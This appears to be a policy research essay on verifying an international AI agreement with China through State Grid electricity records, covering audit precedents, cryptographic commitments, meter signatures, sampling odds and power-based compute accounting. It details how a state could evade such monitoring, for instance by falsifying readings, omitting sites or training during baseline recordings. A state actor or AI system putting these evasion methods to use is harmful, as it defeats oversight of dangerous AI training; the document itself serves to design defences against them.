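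Four years into the arrangement, Americans still disagree about how good the access is. In February 2026, the head of the US securities regulator told senators that new PCAOB members would examine whether access in China was robust, amid suspicions that Beijing was gaming the agreement, according to Roland's *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance* (2026). That October, the PCAOB's chairman spent four days in mainland China, watching inspections in Shanghai and meeting senior regulators in Beijing. China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) describes the trip as part of an effort to sustain the agreement. It was the first such visit by a head of the PCAOB, and the American side repeated that it wouldn't lower its inspection standards, according to Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026).

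### Meter data given to researchers

State Grid has also shared meter data with researchers, whose papers anyone abroad can read. The Hangzhou study of the recovery from Covid-19 and the Shanghai recession index both used such data. In return, State Grid and the authorities got economic research they could use.

Foreign readers of papers based on State Grid data get maps and averages instead of the meter readings. They can check a paper's reasoning but not whether State Grid supplied complete data. State Grid can choose which researchers get data and which records they see.

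Publishing the readings without names would help a verifier only a little. The verifier could study ordinary loads in China and test methods for finding data centers, but couldn't tie a suspicious load to a building. Removing names would protect large sites less than households. Thousands of flats have similar consumption, but a province may have only one data center that draws a steady 100,000 kW and doubled its load in a particular month. State Grid would therefore have a good reason to leave its largest customers out of any public dataset.

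### Whether the same conditions would hold for an AI data center

In each case, China had something to gain from sharing records, but it also had a way to keep the most sensitive ones back:

| Case | Record that foreigners got | What China could gain | How China could keep a record back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind farms | Monthly readings and sales receipts | Income from carbon credits | Leave the project out of the scheme |
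| Carbon border levy | Annual plant data, once declarations begin | Lower charges on exports | Let the importer use default values |
| Audit inspections | Auditors' complete working papers | Continued access to US stock exchanges | Take the company off the exchange |
| Research papers | Maps, indexes and averages | Useful research | Choose which data to share |

China appears to have used this option two weeks before the audit agreement was signed, when five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. They gave commercial and administrative reasons, but leaving would also put their future audits beyond the PCAOB's reach. The PCAOB could accept this because its job is to protect investors in companies listed in the United States. If an AI agreement let China withdraw its most sensitive data centers, it would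 no longer cover the sites that mattered most.

The incentives also differ. Wind farm owners had to register and show their records to earn credits, whereas the owner of an undeclared data center avoids the limits by staying out. The CDM is therefore a reasonable model for checking declared sites but offers almost no help in finding undeclared ones.

Evidence like the CDM's could be quite useful for a declared commercial data center. On H100 chips, a training run of 10²⁷ operations would use as much electricity as the entire 100,000 kW site consumes in nearly four months. That calculation would require only monthly bills, not the quarter-hour readings that Chinese officials might be more reluctant to release.

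The verifier would also want bills and proof of payment, because these again involve two companies with different interests. If State Grid hid 20,000 kW of the site's load by lowering the site's real bill, it would lose about 88 million yuan a year at half a yuan per kWh. But it would lose nothing if it charged the site the full amount and gave the verifier a false bill. The central government could also compensate State Grid or order it to accept the loss. So commercial interests are a useful safeguard against cheating by a data center's owner, but they offer only weak protection if the state is cheating.

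Records from a data center that works for the military or develops the government's most advanced AI would be much harder to obtain. The audit agreement shows that Beijing can release records it has long treated as sensitive, even those of large state-owned companies, when refusing would do China enough harm. But those records mainly concerned past accounts, and releasing them preserved Chinese companies' access to the world's largest stock market. A sensitive data center's records could reveal a current military or technological advantage, so China would probably want something of similar value in return.

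If China stopped cooperating, the PCAOB could also declare that it was obstructing inspections again without waiting for the next annual review, and two years of such findings would lead to a trading ban. An AI agreement would need a comparable response to a missing or refused record. Otherwise, China could collect the benefits at the start and then gradually supply fewer records.

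## Whether a verifier could trust records supplied by the state

If China signed an AI agreement and its grid companies began sending a foreign verifier the load profile of every declared data center, the verifier would have to decide how much to trust those records. Because the state holds them, the verifier would have reasons both to trust and to doubt them.

### The case for central custody

Cooperation would take little effort from China. Smart meters already cover close to 100 percent of customers, according to Zhou and colleagues, so the first records could arrive before anyone installed new equipment. The grid companies can also analyze readings quickly. In February 2020, they took only days to tell officials which firms had reopened, and exporting the load profiles of 500 data centers would be a smaller job.

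*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, describes electricity records as generally less sensitive than other sources of intelligence, and therefore easier to share. It also expects that once someone finds a site using an anomalous amount of power, domestic authorities or international inspectors could inspect it.

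Because cooperating takes so little effort, a refusal would be grounds for suspicion. A country with hundreds of small utilities could plausibly blame a missing record on one company's old equipment, but the Chinese government would find it hard to use that excuse for a 100,000 kW site in Guizhou.

Central custody also makes it easier to compare the records a large site leaves, from its bill to the substation's readings. The grid company's dispatchers need the true load to run the grid, so if the company gave the verifier a false record, it would probably keep a true one too. An employee could leak the true record, or a later government could publish it.

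### The case against

With a single order, the Chinese government could make State Grid withhold, delay or rewrite all of its electricity usage records, and no rival company or independent regulator would have figures to contradict them.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes checking a state's compliance from ordinary security problems, in which an inspector can normally trust somebody in the chain, such as the manufacturer or the cloud provider. When a government coordinates the cheating, all of them may collude.

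Scher and Thiergart suggest that, because a state might spend billions of dollars on evading an agreement, verification should make cheating many times more expensive, for example by making a banned training run take 100 times as long. Subtracting 20,000 kW from each reading in a file costs almost nothing, so by that standard, a record that the verifier can't check against anything else is very weak evidence.

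Centrally held records give a verifier much better evidence against a data center's owner, or a province that is hiding something from Beijing, than against Beijing itself. A record that shows a violation is also more believable than one that shows none, because the government is unlikely to invent evidence against itself.

### Refusal, omission and falsification

**Refusal** is the easiest failure to notice. The grid company might send nothing, send the records months late or redact half of them. The remedy is a rule that sets consequences for refusing. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors in nuclear non-proliferation can presume that a state which won't cooperate is hiding a violation, and that an agreement could also make refusal itself a violation.

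Such a rule needs to allow for unintentional gaps, because even if State Grid met its target for large customers, a site would lack data for three or four days a year. The meter's running total would still show how much electricity the site used over the missing days. A deadline and a fixed limit on missing days would stop the company from using delays to withhold data.

**Omission** of a site is harder to notice because every record the verifier receives may be accurate. Tests of the delivered files cannot reveal the missing site, so the verifier needs evidence from another source.

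Satellites can find larger data centers. One with 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10,000 kW of heat from a building of roughly 2,000 square meters, and usually needs cooling towers or large chillers to remove it. In the United States, only 3 percent of commercial buildings up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so one on such a small building stands out. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a computer program that found every data center above 10,000 kW in its sample of satellite images but none of the smaller ones.

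Those results assume that nobody is trying to hide the building. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a state is trying to, hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out, although the largest would be difficult to conceal. On the order of a million AI chips worldwide have no known owner. Tracking chips from the factory would reduce that number over time, but wouldn't find chips already in hidden buildings.

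Grid employees are another source of information. A 100,000 kW site needs a high-voltage connection, so engineers, dispatchers and meter technicians would know about it. Baker and colleagues propose that the inspected state regularly send relevant employees to an office that the verifier secures, where each could speak privately without standing out as an informer. These employees could include grid staff, but China would have to protect them from its secrecy and data laws. Even then, the method depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are to the state.

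The grid company's list becomes more useful once another source has pointed to a building. The verifier can ask for the record at that address, and if the company says it has no such customer, inspectors can visit. The agreement could require the company to submit a complete, dated list of customers above 10,000 kW in advance, to prevent it from adding the site afterwards.

**Falsification** means that the record for a listed site arrives on time but contains wrong numbers. The remedies in the following sections mostly address this problem, and none of them can be used to find a site missing from the list.

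### A fingerprint every day

The cheapest safeguard is to make the grid company fix its account early. It can do this with a commitment, a short cryptographic fingerprint of a record that reveals any later change. The procedure has four steps:

1. At the end of the day, the company assembles a site's 96 readings, the running totals, the multiplier and any readings the master station rejected. It adds a long random number so that nobody can work out the contents by trying likely load profiles.
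2. It puts the file through a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any length into a fingerprint of, say, 32 bytes.
3. It sends the fingerprint to the verifier the next morning and keeps the file.
4. If the verifier later asks for the record, the company hands over the file with its random number. The verifier repeats the calculation and compares the results.

Changing a single reading in a file from 25,000 to 20,000 kWh gives the file a very different hash. If the hash function is sound, nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash.

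The company can also cover all 500 sites with one fingerprint. It combines the sites' fingerprints in pairs and repeats this with the results until one is left. Nine rounds are enough, because 2⁹ is 512. The verifier stores 32 bytes a day, or less than 12 kilobytes a year. To let the verifier check one site's record, the company supplies the file and nine other fingerprints, which reveal nothing about the readings of the other 499 sites.

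Zhou and colleagues review a method for sharing electricity data that works on the same principle. It puts only the fingerprints on a blockchain and stores the readings separately. A verifier that receives the fingerprints directly doesn't need the blockchain, because the grid company can't alter the verifier's copy.

Daily fingerprints are useful because the company has to settle on its numbers before it knows which site the verifier will ask about. Without the fingerprints, if the verifier asked for a year of records in December, the company would have had a year to edit them and could tailor them to whatever the verifier seemed to suspect.

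Records also change for legitimate reasons, such as late readings and replaced meters. The company could send a second fingerprint for each correction, along with the reason, and keep the original. Inspectors should visit any site with far more corrections than its neighbors. The agreement should also explicitly authorize the fingerprints, because the Data Security Law defines data so broadly that a cautious official might treat them as a data export.

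A commitment cannot show that a reading was false when it was first recorded. Software could subtract 20,000 kW from every reading as it arrived, and the fingerprint would then match the false record.

### Readings signed by the meter

To detect that software, the verifier needs evidence created before the reading reached the master station. The meter's signature on each reading would be enough if the grid company included it in the files it commits to. If each reading also has a serial number, a deleted reading leaves a gap in the sequence.

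Whether a verifier could trust a meter's signature depends on who creates the private key that the meter signs with. Zhou and colleagues describe identity-based encryption, in which a system administrator generates and distributes all the private keys. If State Grid administered a signature system built this way, it could sign any reading in any meter's name. In certificateless systems, no outside party issues the complete private key, so users need to place less trust in the operator. The simplest arrangement for a verifier would be a new meter whose chip creates its own key while both sides watch. The verifier would then record the matching public key.

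The cost of replacing meters would be limited because an agreement would need to cover only the declared sites. If 500 sites have an average of three supply lines each, they would need 1,500 meters, compared with the 89 million for which State Grid sought bids in 2024.

Both governments would also have to trust the new meters. Baker and colleagues discuss this problem for sensors in data centers, where the verifier worries about tampering and the host worries about espionage. They suggest choosing a simple design that both sides examine and use, putting the devices in tamper-evident cases, and dismantling a random sample. The host could also keep the devices off the internet and limit how much data leaves them. Baker and colleagues warn that all this would be challenging, but a meter that only takes and signs readings is much simpler than an AI chip.

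A signature proves which meter produced a number, but not that the number is right. If someone installs different instrument transformers or runs a cable around the meter, an untampered chip will sign a false reading, so somebody still has to inspect the wiring.

### Random checks of declared sites

An inspector can compare a site's record with a measurement from the verifier's own meter. Physical inspection has the strongest precedent of any verification method and is ready to use now, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), but it takes a lot of labor and can't provide continuous monitoring. A verifier might therefore check a random sample of sites.

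Suppose there are N declared sites, k of them have false records, and the verifier checks n. The chance of catching at least one false record is

P = 1 − C(N − k, n) ÷ C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that the sample contains only honest records.

With 500 sites, 5 false records and 50 checks, all five false records have to fall among the 450 sites that nobody checks. The chance of that is

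(450 × 449 × 448 × 447 × 446) ÷ (500 × 499 × 498 × 497 × 496) ≈ 0.59

so the verifier catches at least one 41 percent of the time. To reach 90 percent, it has to check 184 sites.

| Sites checked, out of 500 | 1 false record | 5 false records | 25 false records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10% | 41% | 93% |
| 100 | 20% | 67% | 99.7% |
| 184 | 37% | 90% | over 99.9% |

Sampling is much better at detecting widespread cheating than at finding a single false record. A state that wanted to hide one large training run might need to falsify only one record, and the verifier would have to check 450 of the 500 sites for a 90 percent chance of finding it. It would make sense to check the largest sites every time and sample the rest, because a false record at a small site can hide only a small amount of computing.

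Repeating the draw also helps. If the verifier checks a new random sample of 50 records every month and the same five records stay false, the chance of catching at least one rises to 88 percent after four months and 99.8 percent after twelve. If only one record is false, the chance is 72 percent after twelve months. This schedule requires 600 visits a year, which would occupy five or six full-time teams if each visit took two days.

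These percentages depend on several assumptions, most importantly that every site is on the list. The sample contains only declared sites, so if the state does all its banned work at undeclared ones, the verifier could check all 500 declared sites and find nothing. KPMG Huazhen made a similar mistake with its list of system changes.

The formula also assumes that the state can't predict the draw and that a check always exposes a false record. If a check exposes a false record only 80 percent of the time, the chance of detection falls from 41 percent to 34 percent.

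Finally, inspectors can detect falsification with their own meter only if the falsification continues during their visit, because the meter takes no readings until it is attached. A hidden cable is hard to remove in an afternoon, but an official could switch off a program that alters readings as soon as the inspectors arrived.

The verifier can check the grid company's records by leaving its own sealed meter at every declared site. Suppose that by 1 March it has received cryptographic fingerprints of all the February records. It then picks 50 sites at random, and inspectors read the sealed meters there while the company reveals the 50 matching records. The company can no longer change February's numbers at this point, and it had to choose them without knowing which sites the verifier would check.

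The two sets of readings would never agree exactly. If each meter is accurate to within half a percent, they can differ by about 1 percent without any tampering, which is 1,000 kW at a 100,000 kW site. That margin could hide around 900 H100s, at 1.1 kW per chip including cooling.

### Answers without the readings

China might accept checks on its records but object to sharing the load profiles, which may reveal trade secrets. Cryptographers have developed ways to answer questions about data without sharing it.

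A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose an agreement bans training runs above 10²⁷ operations. A run of that size would use at least 278 million kWh on H100s. The grid company could prove that the readings behind the year's 365 fingerprints add up to less than that. The verifier would check the proof against the fingerprints it already had, without seeing any readings.

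According to Zhou and colleagues, these proofs need a lot of computation and communication, which makes them hard to apply directly to data from huge numbers of devices. Adding up one site's 35,040 readings is a far smaller task than searching the accounts of Zhejiang's 22 million customers, so these demands matter less for declared sites than for a search.

The proof applies only to the committed data and cannot show that the site's usage was recorded accurately. If a site used 300 million kWh but a false multiplier halved its record, the company would commit to 150 million kWh and correctly prove that this figure was below 278 million, even though the site's actual usage was above it.

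Hiding the readings can make false ones harder to detect, because a person looking at the full record might notice that the current and the power don't match. The agreement could require the company to prove that the two are consistent and that the running total never falls. It would still need random checks with the verifier's own meter to test whether the committed numbers match the electricity used at the real site.

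**Secure multiparty computation** lets several parties calculate a joint result without showing one another their figures, which could help with sites that have more than one supplier. The data center, for example, draws 40,000 kW from the grid and 60,000 kW from its own solar plant at midday. The grid company and the plant's owner agree on a secret random number, say 17,300. The grid company adds it to its figure and sends the verifier 57,300, while the plant's owner subtracts it and sends 42,700. The verifier adds the two and gets 100,000 kW without learning how much came from each source. (Real systems let the numbers wrap around at a fixed maximum so that the disguised figures reveal nothing.) But either party could start with a false figure, which would make the total false.

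**Trusted data spaces** are the Chinese version of this idea with the most official support. In December 2024, the National Data Administration and four other bodies encouraged companies to use them, along with blockchains and privacy-preserving computation. In *Research on the application of trusted data space in the power industry* (2026), Guo, Zhu and Ding propose such a space for the companies involved in electricity trading. All three work for the data arm of the state-owned China Electronics Corporation.

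A data space could be politically suitable for an agreement because China already promotes the technology and the readings could stay in the country. But it provides trust among Chinese companies, and Chinese operators run the computers and enforce the rules. A foreign verifier would have no assurance that the system ran the agreed calculation on the agreed data.

Baker and colleagues suggest a different way to analyze sensitive data, which they call a trusted cluster. The verifier can trust the calculation because it supplies and guards the computers. The inspected state controls the cluster's outside connections and supervises the staff, so it can limit what information gets out. A small cluster in Beijing or Guiyang could easily hold a year of load profiles, but the records going into it would still need checking.

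**Differential privacy**, by contrast, is the wrong tool for this job. It protects individuals by adding random noise to published results. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one customer, a method M has to satisfy

Pr[M(D) gives a result in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) gives a result in S] + δ

for every set of results S. With a small ε and δ, the published result looks almost the same whether or not a particular customer is in the data. A verifier wants to learn about one particular customer, which is precisely what the method prevents.

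Noise that protects a customer's privacy can also hide the electricity use a verifier needs to check. In a common form of differential privacy, the average size of the noise is the most that one customer could add to the total, divided by the privacy parameter ε. If ε is 1, a total for 1,000 homes that could each draw up to 10 kW needs noise of about 10 kW. That is only about 1 percent of the total if the homes average 1 kW each. A single data center that could draw 100,000 kW needs noise of about 100,000 kW, as much as its maximum draw.

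Zhou and colleagues cite a study that concluded that even improved differential privacy methods need to pool data from about a thousand meters. Differential privacy could therefore protect households in a published regional total, but a grid company that applied it to data from declared data centers would provide almost no information.

### Measuring power inside the site

A verifier that needs its own meter to check the grid company's record could rely on that meter in place of most of the record. Baker and colleagues estimate that a few standard electricity meters could measure a whole data center. A meter on the power supply to each server would show how many hours the chips had run. Measuring every chip precisely could require redesigning the servers and adding thousands of small devices at a single site.

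A single meter at the gate measures the electricity used by cooling, networking and ordinary processors as well as by AI chips, so the verifier has to estimate how much the other equipment uses before it can infer anything about the chips. More meters reduce the error in that estimate but intrude further on the owner's business.

Inspectors would have to look for hidden cables and backup generators that could supply power the meters don't record. They could also compare the meter readings with the heat removed by the site's cooling system, because nearly all the electricity a data center uses turns into heat. If a site claimed to draw 80,000 kW while its cooling plant removed 100,000 kW of heat, the difference would suggest that some of its power was unmetered.

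#### Comparing the power with the declared equipment

Scher and Thiergart call one simple test power accounting. The verifier works out how much power the declared chips should use and compares this with the meter. Suppose a site declares 80,000 H100s in servers rated at 880 watts per chip, and its PUE is 1.25. At full load it should draw

80,000 × 0.88 × 1.25 = 88,000 kW

If the declared chips need 88,000 kW at full use and the meter shows 100,000 kW, the extra 12,000 kW could be running almost 11,000 undeclared H100s. The test is weaker when the declared chips are partly idle, because undeclared chips can then use the spare power without pushing the total above 88,000 kW. Scher and Thiergart also consider the test difficult at sites that mix old chips with new ones, or AI chips with other computers.

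Baker and colleagues describe a more ambitious method, compute accounting, which checks whether the declared work explains all the time the chips were running:

hours explained = declared operations ÷ (a chip's maximum operations per hour × share of the maximum achieved)

If the site declares a training run of 10²⁶ operations and its H100s reach half their maximum speed, the run accounts for about 55.6 million chip-hours. Running 80,000 chips for 30 days gives 57.6 million chip-hours, which leaves about 2 million unexplained, enough for about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations. That is small for such a large site, but it exceeds the 10²⁴ operations at which Scher and colleagues would ban a training run.

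The share of maximum speed is an estimate. If an honest operator reached only 45 percent, the same run would take 61.7 million chip-hours, and the verifier would wrongly treat 6 million of them as unexplained. Baker and colleagues suggest helping operators run their chips more efficiently so that fewer honest ones fail the test. They expect methods that observe chips from outside to work best where a fairly small amount of undeclared computing is tolerable.

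#### How much a perfect meter could miss

A trustworthy meter still leaves considerable room for cheating, because the energy that a calculation uses depends on how the chip does it. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how much hidden computing a power record fails to exclude. Leaving aside changes in cooling and other overheads, their limit from energy is

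hidden share = h × (r_high − r_low) ÷ r_hidden

Here h is the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work uses. The declared work uses between r_low and r_high units of energy per operation, and a hidden operation uses at least r_hidden. A cheat does the declared work with as little energy as possible, lets the verifier assume it took more, and uses the difference for hidden operations.

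For example, suppose the declared work takes half the machine's capacity and uses between 1 and 1.4 units of energy per operation, while hidden operations use 0.5. The hidden share is 0.5 × 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4, or 40 percent of the machine's capacity. If the verifier can narrow the range to between 1 and 1.05, the hidden share falls to 5 percent.

Kimpson and colleagues measured how much computing work an operator could hide on Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, the hidden work came to 1.16 times the machine's capacity. This ratio can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a less precise number format that the chip processes twice as fast. A schedule they designed to match the expected energy use hid work equal to at least 0.41 of capacity. The figure fell to 0.059 when the verifier could rerun the declared work under known conditions and the operator faced the tightest restrictions.

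The difference could determine whether a ban is enforceable. The 100,000 kW data center in the earlier examples can do about 3.2 × 10²⁷ operations a year. If the A100 results carried over, a hidden share of 0.41 would leave room for 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations, enough for a training run that Aguirre's proposal would ban. A share of 0.059 would leave room for 1.9 × 10²⁶, well below that limit. Power measurement is therefore much more useful when the operator also lets the verifier repeat some of its work.

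#### Recognizing the declared work

Scher and Thiergart suggested another approach, which is to record the power use of permitted work while inspectors have temporary access to the code, and later flag any power use that differs. Without such recordings, they thought, a state could easily disguise training, for instance by running it 20 percent slower.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested whether banned training could be detected from the supply current of one Nvidia H200 chip, measured with a probe that the verifier controls. A statistical model fitted only to recordings of inference and idling flagged at least 99.9 percent of five-second periods of banned training, including training disguised in five ways. When short training sessions alternated with inference, the model detected all 188 sessions, typically within 3 seconds, and raised one false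 alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

The method failed when the original recordings were wrong. If they left out idling, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 percent of the time the chip was idle, so the verifier would at least know something was wrong. A dishonest operator could do more damage by secretly training during the recording. Adding 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes used to set the alarm threshold made the monitor completely miss one kind of hidden training. The monitor raised no extra alarms and still caught ordinary training when Kimpson tested it with a known example.

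The verifier controlled the probe throughout, and the analysis worked as intended. The operator only had to influence what the probe measured while the inspector was establishing the baseline. Inspectors would therefore have to be sure which code was running during those recordings, which Scher and Thiergart warn is also difficult.

A meter for the whole site is less vulnerable to this trick if it looks for the rhythm of training instead of comparing the load with a baseline. Kimpson and colleagues simulated such a meter and tested eight ways of hiding a large training run from it. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per cycle hampered the detector, which still caught at least 87 percent of runs within a day. In small experiments, this disguise increased the computing needed to reach the same result by 93 to 267 percent, far short of the hundredfold increase that Scher and Thiergart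 would like.

#### What the host would have to accept

A verifier's meter would put a foreign device inside a sensitive Chinese data center. Baker and colleagues borrow a solution from the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors read their devices at nuclear sites under the site owner's supervision. The devices therefore don't have to transmit data abroad, and the owner can examine a random sample of them for hidden functions. China might also accept a neutral body more readily than American inspectors, but such a body would take longer to set up and would lack the intelligence services that a large state could use to look for sites missing from the list.
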